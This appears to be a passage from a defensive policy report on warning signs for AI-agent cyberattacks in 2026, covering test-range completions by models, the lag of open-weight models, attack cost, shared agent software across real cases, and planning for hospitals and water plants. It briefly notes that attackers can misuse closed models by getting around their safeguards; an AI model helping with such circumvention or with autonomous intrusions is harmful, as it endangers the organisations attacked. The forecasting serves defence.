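| Unrelated attackers adopt the same agent software | About two months before a wider rise, but only weeks once investigators publish |
| A government agency reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks | None, and up to three months late |
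| Annual crime or incident totals rise | None, and up to 14 months late |

The estimate that partial runs give two months of warning comes from The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got halfway through the range on average, and Mythos Preview completed it in April. There could be no warning if agents lack only one skill, so testers should check whether every run stops at the same step. If so, a small improvement could be enough to complete the chain.

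In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which is the longest advance warning anyone has measured. This is a fair estimate of the time left before attackers can use a comparable model without a company monitoring them. During that time, some attackers can still misuse closed models by getting around their safeguards or buying access illegally.

Cost could give a more continuous signal. Someone who knows roughly what criminals earn from attacking a small company could track the cost per successful attack, counting failed attempts, and see when such companies become worth attacking. Costs can fall abruptly when a new model comes out, so this might give several months' warning or none. The estimate also requires a realistic success rate against defended networks, and nobody has published one.

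The best warning sign in real attacks in 2026 was probably that different attackers were adopting the same agent software. The attackers in the Zhuhai, Taiwan and Thailand cases had all done so by mid-July, nearly two months before the rise that the NCSC dates to September. But investigators didn't publish the Zhuhai case until about the end of July or the Taiwan case until mid-August, so defenders who relied on public reports had at most a month's warning. In October, after the rise had begun, attackers reportedly used another agent framework to compromise the European Commission, according to Martin, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using that framework. If investigators shared findings with each other sooner, even unfinished ones, defenders would gain more warning time than they would from better forecasts.

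The most informative missing test would have people or AI systems try to remove the agent during the attack. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges. If agents began to succeed against competent defenders, the result would matter to well-run organisations that can reasonably discount Zero Energy. If open-weight models kept their present lag, those organisations would then have four to seven months before one could do the same.

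An indicator also has to avoid false alarms. Scores on capture-the-flag tasks rose for years without a wave of AI crime, so people would soon have stopped listening to anyone who treated every new record as an emergency. Complete runs on ranges are a better indicator because they happen less often and measure something closer to an attack. If defenders had treated Mythos Preview's first complete run in April as the alarm, they would have had about five months' warning before September.

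Five months is long enough to put in place most of the basic measures the NCSC recommends, but not to replace a hospital's old scanners or a water plant's control system. Hospitals and water plants would have to start before any of these indicators changed, and choose a date using forecasts that have usually underestimated the pace of progress. It therefore makes sense for them to plan for the earliest plausible date, estimated from the faster doubling time, a large token budget and the success rate an attacker would accept.
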